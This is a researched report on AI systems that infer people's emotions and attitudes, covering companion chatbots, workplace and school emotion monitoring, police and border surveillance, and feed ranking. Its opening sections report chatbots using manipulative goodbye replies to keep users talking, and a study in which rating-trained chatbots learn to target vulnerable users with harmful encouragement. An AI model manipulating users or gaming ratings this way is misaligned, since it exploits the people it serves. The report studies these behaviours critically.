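| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

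All five manipulative replies kept people on the app longer. The promise of "one more thing" produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply, though the paper's text gives a maximum of 14. The multiple is high because people who received a neutral reply rarely wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added just over three messages and less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the chatbot's "one more thing" reply, and anger led some people to respond to its other replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying the conversation. Guilt played no measurable part, perhaps because they had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

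Delaying a single goodbye does very little harm, but the experiment can't show what happens to someone who has used a companion every night for a year, or to a teenager. In another study, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so this tactic doesn't seem to need a relationship, though appeals to guilt might.

Users may not put enough pressure on companies to make them drop the most effective tactic. Readers recognised the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but were no more likely to say they would quit the app. They objected much more to the clingy and forceful replies, which kept people for less time.

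It is unclear why the apps behave this way. Developers may have instructed the chatbots to keep users from leaving, or the chatbots may have learned to do so through training for engagement. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the roles they wrote. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but one app isn't enough to prove that its business model is the reason.

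### Which effects depended on reading emotions

The goodbye replies did not require reading the user's emotions. Everyone in a group received the same scripted sentence, whatever their mood, and software can detect a goodbye from a list of common phrases. The fake accounts in the institute's test did not require reading emotions either.

Gemini could respond to worry or irritation in what DeepMind's participants typed, but the study did not test whether this made it more effective. Sabour and colleagues told all their manipulative assistants to reason about emotions and gave all three assistants in the experiment the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction or the scores were necessary.

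The targeting found by Williams and colleagues depended on inferring which users would reward harmful encouragement, not what they felt at that moment. In the calculation above, manipulation raises the chatbot's average rating only if it can recognise the vulnerable 2% of users. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would have to encourage everyone or no one. Encouraging everyone would cut its average rating from 0.790 to 0.116, so training would favour honest advice.

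## Emotion monitoring at work and in schools

Employers and schools can act directly on a guess about someone's mood, because they already decide whom to hire, promote or keep. News coverage makes it hard to tell how often they do, because it tends to list software that companies use alongside products merely on sale and ideas that exist only in patent filings. Some of the listed tools don't infer emotions at all.

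### What employers use, what they can buy and what exists on paper

The examples in the table come mainly from Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, *AB 1883* (2026).

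| Tool | Status | What it examines | What it infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito voice software (now Verint) | In use at the insurers MetLife and Humana, according to a union federation | Call-centre agents' voices | Emotion, tiredness |
| Patty, a headset assistant | In testing at Burger King since early 2026 | Cashiers' words | Whether they said "please" and "thank you" |
| Visage Technologies cameras | In use in trucks | Drivers' faces | Fatigue, lost concentration |
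| SmartCap headband | On sale | Brain waves | Fatigue |
| MorphCast, with a Zoom extension | On sale | People in video meetings | Emotion |
| Aware, for Slack | On sale | Employees' chat messages | "Sentiment and toxicity" |
| Imentiv AI | On sale | Job candidates' faces and voices | Emotion |
| Filings by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta | Patents and applications | Voice, expressions or body language | Emotion |

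MetLife has for years used software that analyzes the energy, pace and tone of agents' voices, according to Tech Brew. When an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup appears on the screen as a reminder to perk up. The software can measure energy and pace, but it has to infer tiredness from them, and it can be wrong about someone who simply speaks slowly.

Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Patty tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", and also gives an alert when a soda fountain runs low. Tech Brew describes it as rating workers' friendliness, which makes it sound like the MetLife tool. But software can check for "please" and "thank you" by detecting the words alone, however warm or sullen the cashier sounds. If a manager treats the tally as a measure of friendliness, it is the manager who is inferring emotion, not the software.

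Driver monitoring is mostly meant to detect fatigue or inattention. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) describes truck cameras that scan the driver's face for signs of either. Fatigue shows partly in the face, as emotions are supposed to, but researchers can check a fatigue alarm against lane departures and crashes. They have no comparable events for checking a warmth score.

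Patents are the weakest evidence of use, since most never become products, but they are better evidence of what inventors think employers want. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) analysed 86 patent applications for workplace systems. Many treated the software's estimate as the truth about the worker and described employers relying on it for decisions as serious as hiring, firing and calling the police. Most included little or no information about the training data. A system in a Snap patent, described in The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance*, would record "stress" and "disrespect" in an employee's file, where they could inform layoffs and promotions.

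Other filings would give workers more control. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft May Use Emotion Detection for Richer Work Meetings* describes one in which people could tell the system that their resting frown is neutral, or hide negative emotions altogether. Even a working prototype may never be deployed. WeWork once had one that tracked moods in its co-working spaces and rated an uncomfortable smile highly, according to The Irish Times, but the company never rolled it out.

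### Where the adoption figures come from

Andalibi (2024), in *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, states that over 50% of large US employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states. The figure appears to rest on a page about employee monitoring published by the research and consulting firm Gartner. According to SHRM's *Watching the Workers*, Gartner counted large employers that analysed the text of emails, logged computer use or tracked employees' movements, among other things. The share was about 30% in 2015 and 46% in 2018, and Gartner projected that it would soon pass 50%. An employer that tracked its employees' movements would count towards the total even if it did not use emotion AI.

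The figure also appears as a forecast. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports an industry estimate that 50% of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. It cites a 2021 Gartner paper from the "Maverick" series, Gartner's label for deliberately unconventional research. Boyd and Andalibi give a similar forecast, but for "organizations" rather than US employers. Neither forecast shows how many employers use emotion AI this way now.

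Gartner's newer numbers also cover monitoring in general. *The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity* (Turner, 2022) reports that the share of large employers using tools to track workers had doubled to 60% since the start of the pandemic. That implies a starting point of about 30%, which doesn't fit the 46% for 2018 unless the two surveys defined monitoring differently. The Irish Times gives a current figure of nearly two-thirds for monitoring "in some form".

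Market estimates are no more helpful. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* cites a forecast of $9 billion for emotion AI by 2030. Interactions' *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025) cites a forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032 for what the forecaster calls affective computing. The second figure is about 50 times the first, so the two forecasts almost certainly don't cover the same products.

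The most recent field evidence is *Bossware Comes to California*, a report that a coalition of research and labour groups published in October 2026 through the UC Berkeley Labor Center. According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report draws on the experience of 25 workers in industries from health care to sanitation and names dozens of monitoring platforms. It concludes that such software is widespread, especially the kind that collects biometric data. However, 25 accounts can show that a practice exists in an industry but not how common it is, and some biometric data, such as fingerprints, doesn't reveal mood. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, told Lansing that the secret tracking of workers' emotional states was among the scariest things they had learned.

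Workers often can't tell which kind of software their employer is using. KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) describes Pa Vue, a Kaiser Permanente nurse who assesses patients by phone and worries about the AI software her employer runs in the background of her calls. Software that only transcribes a call would look the same to her as software that also scores her voice.

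### One call, from recording to review

Suppose Marta, an agent at an insurance company, takes a call from a man whose wife has just died. She slows down and lowers her voice. Each step in this example follows a practice that workers or their unions have described.

The system records Marta's voice and perhaps some noise on the line, but not the note on her screen saying that the caller cried the last time he rang. It scores her energy, pace and tone. Her voice is quiet and slow, so the scores fall and a coffee-cup prompt appears. The measurements may be correct, but the software wrongly treats a quiet, slow voice as a sign of tiredness rather than tact. Marta can ignore the prompt, but she can't report the mistake unless the company has added a way to do so.

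The California Federation of Labor Unions, whose account appears in the committee's analysis, says the Verint system then sends supervisors a report on which agents received the most suggestions. The report shows only the number of suggestions, not that the caller was bereaved.

A raw count of prompts also fails to account for how many calls each agent takes. If every agent receives a prompt on one call in ten, an agent who takes 60 calls a day collects 120 prompts in a 20-day month, while one who takes 40 calls collects 80. The busier agent looks worse despite sounding no different. An agent who handles death claims will probably look worse still. Ranking agents by this count also puts someone at the top of the list even in a month when everybody does the job well.

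Finally, the number goes into a performance review, where a manager can give it a new meaning. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues about a coworker whose review combined emotion tracking from video with other data. The result suggested the coworker was dissatisfied with the job, and management began to doubt whether the person was "up to the role". In Marta's case, a manager might similarly read 120 coffee cups as a sign of a poor attitude.

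Marta knows why she spoke quietly, but she may never see the score. Her supervisor could replay the call but would first have to suspect a mistake. At her review, Marta would have to dispute a month of prompts from calls she barely remembers. The workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed knew that software was monitoring them, but they also complained that they couldn't see its results or how their employer used them.

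### Performing for the software

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six knew their employers used emotion AI on them. The other nine knew of no such use, so the researchers asked them to imagine that monitoring they already experienced, such as security cameras, could also infer their feelings. The researchers recruited workers who were aware of monitoring in general, rather than of emotion AI, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. A sample like this can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are among workers.

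The participants objected to the loss of privacy as well as the risk of error. Many jobs already require emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings, or at least one's expression, as part of the work. A call-centre agent, for example, stays polite to a rude caller whatever she thinks of him. Her politeness satisfies her employer and also keeps her real feelings private. Emotion AI is supposed to detect those feelings. Roemmich and colleagues use the term "emotional privacy" for what workers stand to lose, and one participant said that even a correct finding that she was happy would be none of her employer's business.

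Monitored workers put more effort into controlling the emotions they showed. One customer service representative said that being prompted by the software to smile more "drains the snot out of" her. A teacher learned to control her face and lower her voice so that the system would not detect stress. Boyd and Andalibi use an older distinction between surface acting, which changes only a person's expression, and deep acting, in which the person tries to change the feeling itself. If workers believe that software can detect a false smile, surface acting no longer feels safe, and they may feel obliged to try to be cheerful. Software that cannot detect false smiles could create the same pressure if workers believe it can.

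In a larger survey, researchers asked 395 US adults about emotion AI at work. They drew 289 from a representative sample and recruited another 106 from groups they thought more exposed to harm: people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness. Andalibi reports that 32% experienced or expected no benefit to themselves and 51% worried about privacy. Respondents also feared that employers would take wrong inferences at face value (36%) and make unjust employment decisions (33%). One expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office".

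Interactions goes further and reports that emotional surveillance causes anxiety and reduces performance. The survey can't support that claim, because it asked people about hypothetical scenarios and didn't measure anyone's work. Its results are better evidence of how many people would distrust such a system from the start. That distrust matters too, because an employer who wants honest information about wellbeing needs people not to hide their feelings.

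Most figures on how monitoring affects staff concern tracking in general rather than emotion monitoring. IT Brew's *When monitoring employees, be ready to answer* (2026) reports a Gartner finding that employees who felt "overmonitored" were up to 24% less inclined to stay. Engagement was 7% lower among employees who had faced consequences because of monitoring. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* describes a strong link between constant tracking and poor mental health. These are associations, and unhappy workers may also be quicker to feel overmonitored. The findings make harm from emotion monitoring plausible, but a system that scores voices could be better or worse for people than one that counts keystrokes.

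### Jobs lost and applicants turned away

In the most serious case from Roemmich and colleagues' interviews, a participant described what happened to a pregnant co-worker in health care. The monitoring picked up the woman's negative emotions, and her employer spoke to her about them and about not being warm enough with patients. She felt forced to reveal her pregnancy. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and although she tried to improve, she had to leave.

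The software may have been right about how she felt. Her employer still treated a symptom of pregnancy as poor performance.

Another participant said his call centre asked employees to sign a document consenting to camera tracking. He said everyone who wanted to keep their job felt obliged to sign, and a co-worker who was unwilling to sign had to leave. The accounts of both departures are second-hand and lack the employers' side or any documents, and other causes may have contributed. They are specific enough to take seriously, though a court would want much more evidence.

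Sánchez told Lansing that *Bossware Comes to California* also includes workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to appeal to. He did not say that emotion scores had led to those dismissals. Other forms of automated monitoring are more clearly linked to discipline. In a filing with the US National Labor Relations Board, cited in the committee's analysis, an Amazon worker described written warnings for 30 minutes of "time off task" in a day and dismissal for 120 minutes. It is far harder for workers to dispute a claim that they weren't warm enough than a claim about minutes.

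Rejected job applicants are in an even weaker position, because they rarely learn why an employer turned them down. Interactions summarises interviews with 14 US job seekers who had been assessed by emotion AI in job interviews. They worried about inaccurate or discriminatory inferences, such as a system expecting women to smile more. Some felt they had to display emotions unnaturally in case it improved the software's assessment of them. They appreciated only being able to record their answers remotely and in their own time, which doesn't require AI. The interviews don't establish that any of them was denied a job because of an emotion score.

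An allegation by the American Civil Liberties Union comes closer to a documented rejection. TokenFeed's *The algorithm wants to know if you seem happy enough*, an anonymous web page, reports that the organisation accuses the interview company HireVue and its client Intuit of denying a deaf applicant fair consideration. The allegation alone does not show that the system scored emotion, because a system can disadvantage a deaf person in other ways, such as by transcribing their speech badly.

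### Teachers and pupils

The teacher in the interviews taught remotely for a US school. Her employer used software to analyse her face and tone of voice as part of her performance metrics. She had chosen not to voice her disagreement with an automated lesson plan, and she worried that the software would reveal it. The school district used the results to "coach" teachers, telling them that they weren't expressing themselves the right way and might not be rehired. She recalled the message about her lesson plans as "That's not how you should be feeling".

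Coaching usually concerns what a teacher does, such as explaining fractions more slowly. Here it extended to her opinion of the material. She might have given the district useful feedback if she had felt free to, but a teacher who has learned to look pleased with a bad lesson plan won't help improve it.

The committee's analysis describes workplaces that use webcam data on eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions to judge whether employees are paying attention. Classroom attention tools apply similar methods to pupils, and a classroom camera could record the same signals. These signals show where a pupil is looking, but a tool has to infer whether the pupil is paying attention, and a child staring out of the window may still be listening. A tool that labels the child bored or confused also infers emotion, with all the problems of reading faces.

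Workers can sometimes resign or complain through a union, but pupils have to attend school and may not understand what the camera is for. Given the teacher's account, a study of pupils could test whether they learn to look attentive instead of following the lesson, and whether they stop showing confusion that a teacher could have helped with.

### The employers' case

Safety is the employers' strongest argument. A business coalition that opposed the California bill, which has since been signed into law, wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help. One worker, a production team leader, told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery, but she feared that software would misread her face, as people already did.

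This argument supports fatigue alarms much better than mood scores, and its strength also depends on who receives the data. The claim that SmartCap's measurements are highly accurate comes from its maker. According to the committee's analysis, the company also says that the customer owns the real-time data and can use it for reports and monitoring. The headband would be a safety device if it only woke drowsy drivers, but an employer that kept the readings could also use them to decide whose contract to renew.

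The case for coaching is that a prompt during a call can still help, whereas a supervisor might listen to a handful of calls weeks later. Supervisors misjudge people too, and they have favourites. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor who studies workplace monitoring, told The Irish Times that cameras tracking expressions could be useful as long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback". By that standard, private prompts could be acceptable, but a ranking sent to supervisors would not be. Stanton also expects less resistance where workers help decide how to use the tools.

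In hiring, employers hope to replace hunches with something more consistent. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes Mark Gray, who in 2018 was looking for ways to improve hiring at Airtame, a company with about 100 employees that could receive hundreds of applications for a job. Gray thought recruiters often chose people they liked over more competent candidates. That is a real problem, but consistency alone wouldn't fix it, because a system could consistently mark down everyone who doesn't smile. To improve on a recruiter, the system would have to predict who does the job well.

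Vendors also claim to improve both performance and wellbeing, while the people being monitored expect the technology to damage both, according to Interactions, which draws on a study of 229 vendors. Some survey respondents saw possible benefits in wellbeing support and safety. SHRM reports that a growing number of employees don't mind being monitored, although its article concerns monitoring in general.

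There is little independent support for these promises. Roemmich and colleagues write that claims of better organisational outcomes are "not scientifically well-established", but elsewhere they call the potential benefits to organisations "well-established", citing the same two Gartner papers both times. They also cite a study in which leading emotion metrics failed to match workers' own reports. The California committee treats it as an open question whether the tools work as advertised, and Tech Brew sees no strong evidence that they improve work.

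A call centre could test much of this by randomly assigning some teams to receive prompts that only the agent sees, others to receive prompts that a supervisor also sees, and the rest to work without the software. After six months, an independent researcher could compare customer complaints, sick leave, resignations and agents' reported stress. If the private prompts worked as well as the shared ones, the company would have no performance reason to send the scores to supervisors.

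## Use by police, border agencies and governments

Travellers can't choose another border guard and prisoners can't switch to another phone company, whereas a worker can sometimes leave an employer who scores her voice. States, unlike employers, can also refuse people entry, detain them and deport them.

Police and governments use machine social reasoning in two main ways. Some systems examine a face or voice for signs of emotion, hostile intent or lying, usually while the person is in front of a camera. Others use language models to read posts, messages and transcribed calls in bulk and pick out people who seem to hold certain attitudes or to be planning something. The best-documented trials of face reading took place before 2025, and most reports of bulk reading by language models are newer.

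### A lie detector at the European border

The European Union put about €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested an automated lie detector in Hungary, Latvia and Greece until 2019. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how it worked. Before the trip, a traveller answered questions from an animated policeman on a home computer, while software examined the traveller's face, gaze and posture through the webcam for "micro gestures" of deception. At the border, a guard scanned a code and saw a score out of 100. The system rated travellers as medium or high risk if it marked enough of their answers as false.

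The developers tested the system on 32 people and reported 75% accuracy. If that means 24 correct verdicts out of 32, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 57% and 89%. The group also included fewer women than men, and fewer Asian and Arab participants than white Europeans.

The Intercept's reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The system marked four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. An honest traveller would fail four questions on average if the 75% accuracy figure applied to single answers and honest answers failed as often as lies passed. The officer said the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. The reporter saw her result only because she filed a data access request.

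Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept that there was no evidence that such gestures are an accurate way to detect lying. A larger trial with the same method would have measured the error rate more precisely, but it couldn't have established a link between the gestures and lying. The European Commission's answer to a parliamentary question (Johansson, 2020, *Parliamentary question*) describes the project as completed and deception detection as one of several components studied. The answer is evidence that the system was tried on real travellers, but not that it was in routine use.

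### Cameras at British ticket barriers

In June 2024 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch published *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*. It had obtained documents showing that eight stations had connected Amazon's image-analysis software to their cameras over the previous two years. The group said some stations analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions. The Press and Journal reports that the documents described how the analysis could be used, including to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

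In The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, a spokesperson for Network Rail, which owns Britain's rail infrastructure, says that no analysis of emotions took place. The company confirmed that it had sent images to Amazon's software to estimate passengers' gender and age range, and said it had since stopped. The cameras photographed people at ticket barriers in stations such as London Euston, Glasgow, Leeds and Reading, as part of a wider trial aimed at trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors.

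Network Rail has confirmed the demographic analysis. Its documents also mention emotion analysis, which the company denies having done. Planning documents can't settle whether it did, but a log of what the software returned for each photograph could.

### Emotion recognition in Chinese policing and prisons

Reports from China are more alarming, but it is harder to tell what is in use. The Star's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021) reports that the human rights group Article 19 found dozens of companies offering emotion recognition for schools, transport and public security. The products included cameras to help police monitor a suspect's face during interrogation. TechNode (2019) reported that Chinese customs used emotion recognition to spot nervousness, aggression and people likely to attack others. It also quoted a Chinese technology blogger who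 called the technology "a bit of a gimmick".

The most serious allegation is that emotion-detection software was tested on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state has detained in large numbers. Towson University's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) quotes a critic who said people under enormous pressure were "understandably nervous and that's taken as an indication of guilt". Better software would not solve this problem, because even a perfect detector of nervousness would flag nearly everyone in an interrogation room, innocent or not.

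The most recent survey is *The party's AI*, by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It describes a facial-recognition roll call at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou that flagged prisoners who seemed angry, after which a prison psychologist intervened. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan says it uses the language model DeepSeek to combine files, conversation records and behavioural data, and to warn of "abnormal emotional fluctuations". One vendor advertises software that scores prisoners for "degree of viciousness".

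Much of this information comes from state media, officials' announcements and advertising. These sources are good evidence of what the authorities want, but whoever produces them has every reason to exaggerate what a system can do, and none of them shows that a prisoner who looked angry was angry.

In 2019, Singapore's prison service was exploring sentiment analysis at Changi Prison, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore prison testing biometrics and video analysis for inmate management*. The system was meant to detect signs of depression, for instance after an emotional family visit, so that officers could offer support. But prisoners can't refuse the camera, and a prisoner who fears that looking gloomy will count against him has good reason to hide his feelings, as monitored employees do.

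### What changes when reading is cheap

States have long been able to collect more conversations than anyone could review. An officer had to listen to each tape or read each letter, so most people's words went unexamined.

A recent American case shows how tight that limit was. In March 2025, senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, an intelligence chief, to review the names on Canary Mission, a website that lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), a federal court ruling, records Hatch's testimony that a small number of analysts would have needed six months to review the names, which was too slow. The department therefore moved people from its counterterrorism, cyber and trade units into a "Tiger Team", which wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names.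 If there had been five analysts working for six months, each would have reviewed about eight names a day, or one an hour.

A language model removes most of the cost of a first reading. Suppose a government wants to read 200 words a day from each of a million people, or 6 billion words in a 30-day month, and a human reviewer reads 200 words a minute for 160 hours a month. Ryan and colleagues found that entry-level content reviewers in China most often earn $420 to $840 a month, so the table uses the midpoint, $630. It also assumes that an American analyst costs $8,000 a month and that a small language model costs $0.50 per million tokens (the word fragments it processes), with four tokens for every three words.

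| Reader | People needed | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| American analysts | 3,125 | $25 million |
| Chinese content reviewers | 3,125 | about $2 million |
| Small language model | none for the first reading | $4,000 |

Even if the model cost ten times as much, it would still cost only about one-fiftieth as much as the Chinese reviewers. The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, which could easily exceed the cost of reading them.

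It also leaves out the work of checking the flags. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1% of everybody else. That makes 10,089 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct. If each took an hour to check, the work would require 63 full-time analysts and cost about $500,000 a month at the American rate, over 100 times as much as the reading. An agency could therefore save a great deal of money by checking carelessly. Human attention is still scarce, but the shortage now comes after the software has flagged a suspect.

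### Visa holders' posts

US immigration authorities now check social media routinely. Three American unions list the rules in UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), part of their lawsuit against the State Department and other agencies. Since June 2025 the State Department has checked the accounts of all applicants for student and exchange visas, and in December 2025 it added applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their dependants. The department publicly announced both steps.

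It is less clear how much of the reading AI does. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* records a March 2025 Axios report that a new initiative, "Catch and Revoke", would use AI to search student visa holders' accounts for sympathy with Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023. The unions allege that the programme includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts. They also allege that the government's systems are powerful enough to process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders, though this would not show that the systems are used that widely. They quote a procurement document in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the deportation agency, says that a contractor's tools find patterns that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". This explains why the agency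 wanted the tools but not how it used them.

The initiative is real, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech* lists the diplomatic cable that launched it among the court exhibits. But the investigations of protesters that Young describes relied on analysts working through lists of names. The evidence that officials searched for disfavoured opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they used software to do it.

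### Prison calls and minority languages

Securus Technologies, an American company that provides phone services to prisons, confirms that it uses AI on prisoners' conversations. It built a model from years of their calls and messages, and the tool had been in early use for a year when Scripps News reported on it. The company's president, Kevin Elder, says it can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", but this is a seller's claim, not a test result. A prisoner who says "I could kill him" about a brother who forgot to visit is rarely planning to do it.

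Prisoners know that Securus records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may train an AI model on the recordings, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring*. They often have no other way to talk to their families. Bianca Tylek, who directs the prison rights group Worth Rises, points out that Securus charges prisoners while it collects their data. Securus also monitors the people prisoners call, who haven't been convicted of anything.

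The prison administration of China's Fujian province said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communication records, family background and risk assessments, according to Ryan and colleagues. The graph is meant to predict how prisoners will behave and suggest how to control them.

Language barriers have also limited surveillance, because censors who read only Chinese can't follow a conversation in Uyghur or Tibetan. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small markets, but Ryan and colleagues found that the state is funding the work through a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, with the stated goal of a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". This shows the purpose of the research, but doesn't show that a finished system is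 already being used to monitor people's messages. Companies in China still advertise for human reviewers who know Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests that the models aren't yet good enough.

### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

Companies that supply language models can try to restrict such uses in their terms. In early 2026 this led to an open conflict between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic sued.

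The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She noted that the department had kept pursuing work with the company, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found no retaliation and accepted that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering options including a review by the full appeals court.

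The dispute is about what the department may do, and it doesn't establish that anyone used Claude for mass surveillance. It does show that a supplier's restrictions are a fragile protection. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a supplier that expects the same treatment may drop its restrictions. If "all lawful purposes" becomes the standard term, only the law will limit domestic surveillance, and much of that law was written when reading everyone's messages was too expensive.

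### Silence and wrongful suspicion

Surveillance can change what people say even if nobody ever acts on their words. The strongest evidence of this chilling effect is Judge Young's ruling of September 2025. After a nine-day trial, Young found that the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security and their subordinates had intentionally acted to chill the speech of noncitizens at universities. AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2* reports that in January 2026 the judge limited the remedies to members of the organisations that had sued.

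The three unions say that members have deleted accounts, removed old posts, stayed away from protests and given up union positions. Sophia Cope, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that some US citizens also keep quiet to protect a partner who holds a visa, according to The Verge Today's *Eff catch and revoke visa social media surveillance lawsuit*. The State Department replied that it would continue to revoke the visas of people who endanger citizens' safety.

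The unions' account is one side of a lawsuit, and they need to show harm to win. Young's finding is firmer, but it concerns a whole campaign that included public threats and arrests, so it can't show how much of the silence is due to AI. As with emotion monitoring at work, people's belief that the software works may be enough to change what they do, whether or not it does work.

The ruling also shows how suspicion can go further than the evidence supports. Homeland Security wrote to the State Department about Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident who had taken part in a protest at Barnard College in New York, and stressed that protesters had distributed flyers written by Hamas. Young notes that there was no allegation or evidence that Chung had distributed any herself. Hatch's office was looking for people who supported terrorist organisations, but nobody had defined "supporting" for it. Hatch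 testified that his analysts looked for indicators and left the judgement to others.

People made those inferences, so the case is not an AI error. But a language model given the same instruction would have to guess what "supporting" means and then apply its guess to a million accounts at once. Being near the flyers could become an indicator for everyone who attended.

### The security case

John Armstrong, the State Department's most senior consular official, gave the bluntest argument for vetting at the trial: "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." One missed attacker can kill many people, so it can be rational to accept many false alarms if they lead only to unnecessary interviews. This argument can justify a second look at someone's application, but it can't justify detaining people because of a flag if fewer than 1% of flags are right.

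Automation could also free scarce specialists for other work. The Tiger Team took analysts away from counterterrorism to read about student protesters, and a language model might have done that reading instead. European officials hoped that iBorderCtrl would let honest travellers through faster. Border guards already judge who looks nervous, and nobody publishes their error rates either.

The case for using these models is strongest where investigators already have a reason to suspect a particular person. A model that summarises a suspect's messages under a court warrant saves time without adding to the number of people being watched. Scanning everyone's messages to find suspects increases that number, and the rarity of attackers makes the task harder.

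### When refusing looks suspicious

Governments may not have to force people to hand over their data. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) argues that AI assistants with access to someone's whole life will soon be able to vouch for that person's character, and that people will share these assessments to gain an advantage. The essay relies on an effect economists call unraveling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described in 1981.

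Suppose five people apply for a flat, and their assistants would rate their reliability at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody shares a rating, the landlord assumes the average, 50. The applicants with 90 and 70 gain by sharing theirs. The average of the other three is then 30, so the applicant with 50 shares too. The remaining two average 20, so the applicant with 30 also gains by sharing. Only the lowest-rated applicant has not shared, and the landlord can infer that this applicant's rating is low.

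People already volunteer data about themselves in some areas. The essay reports that over 21 million American drivers let insurers track their driving in return for discounts, and that Zhima Credit, a voluntary Chinese scoring service, claims more than 700 million users. The practice hasn't spread further because sharing usually takes effort and people can embellish what they share. The essay expects AI to remove both obstacles, since an assistant that sees everything could produce a credible reference with almost no effort from the user.

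The argument assumes that people stay silent only because they have something to hide. If many reliable people refuse on principle, the landlord can't conclude much from a refusal. In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of participants would let a home robot record them continuously, though they didn't risk losing a flat by refusing. Privacy laws can't stop people from volunteering their data, as the essay says, but a law could forbid landlords or officials to ask for an assessment or use one, and sharing it would then bring no advantage.

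The pressure to agree to a test would be greatest when an official asks. iBorderCtrl argued on its website that because its test was voluntary, problems with discrimination and human dignity "therefore cannot occur". But a traveller who refused the test would still have had to face a border guard, who might well have wondered why they had refused.

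## Ranking systems that predict reactions and spread hostility

A social media feed also depends on guesses about people, but no officer or manager looks at those guesses. Engagement-based ranking, which sorts posts by users' predicted reactions, is a very narrow kind of social reasoning. To predict that a woman will comment on a post about cyclists, the system only needs records showing that people with a history like hers tend to comment on similar posts.

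### How a feed scores posts

An engagement-based system estimates the probability of each kind of reaction, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

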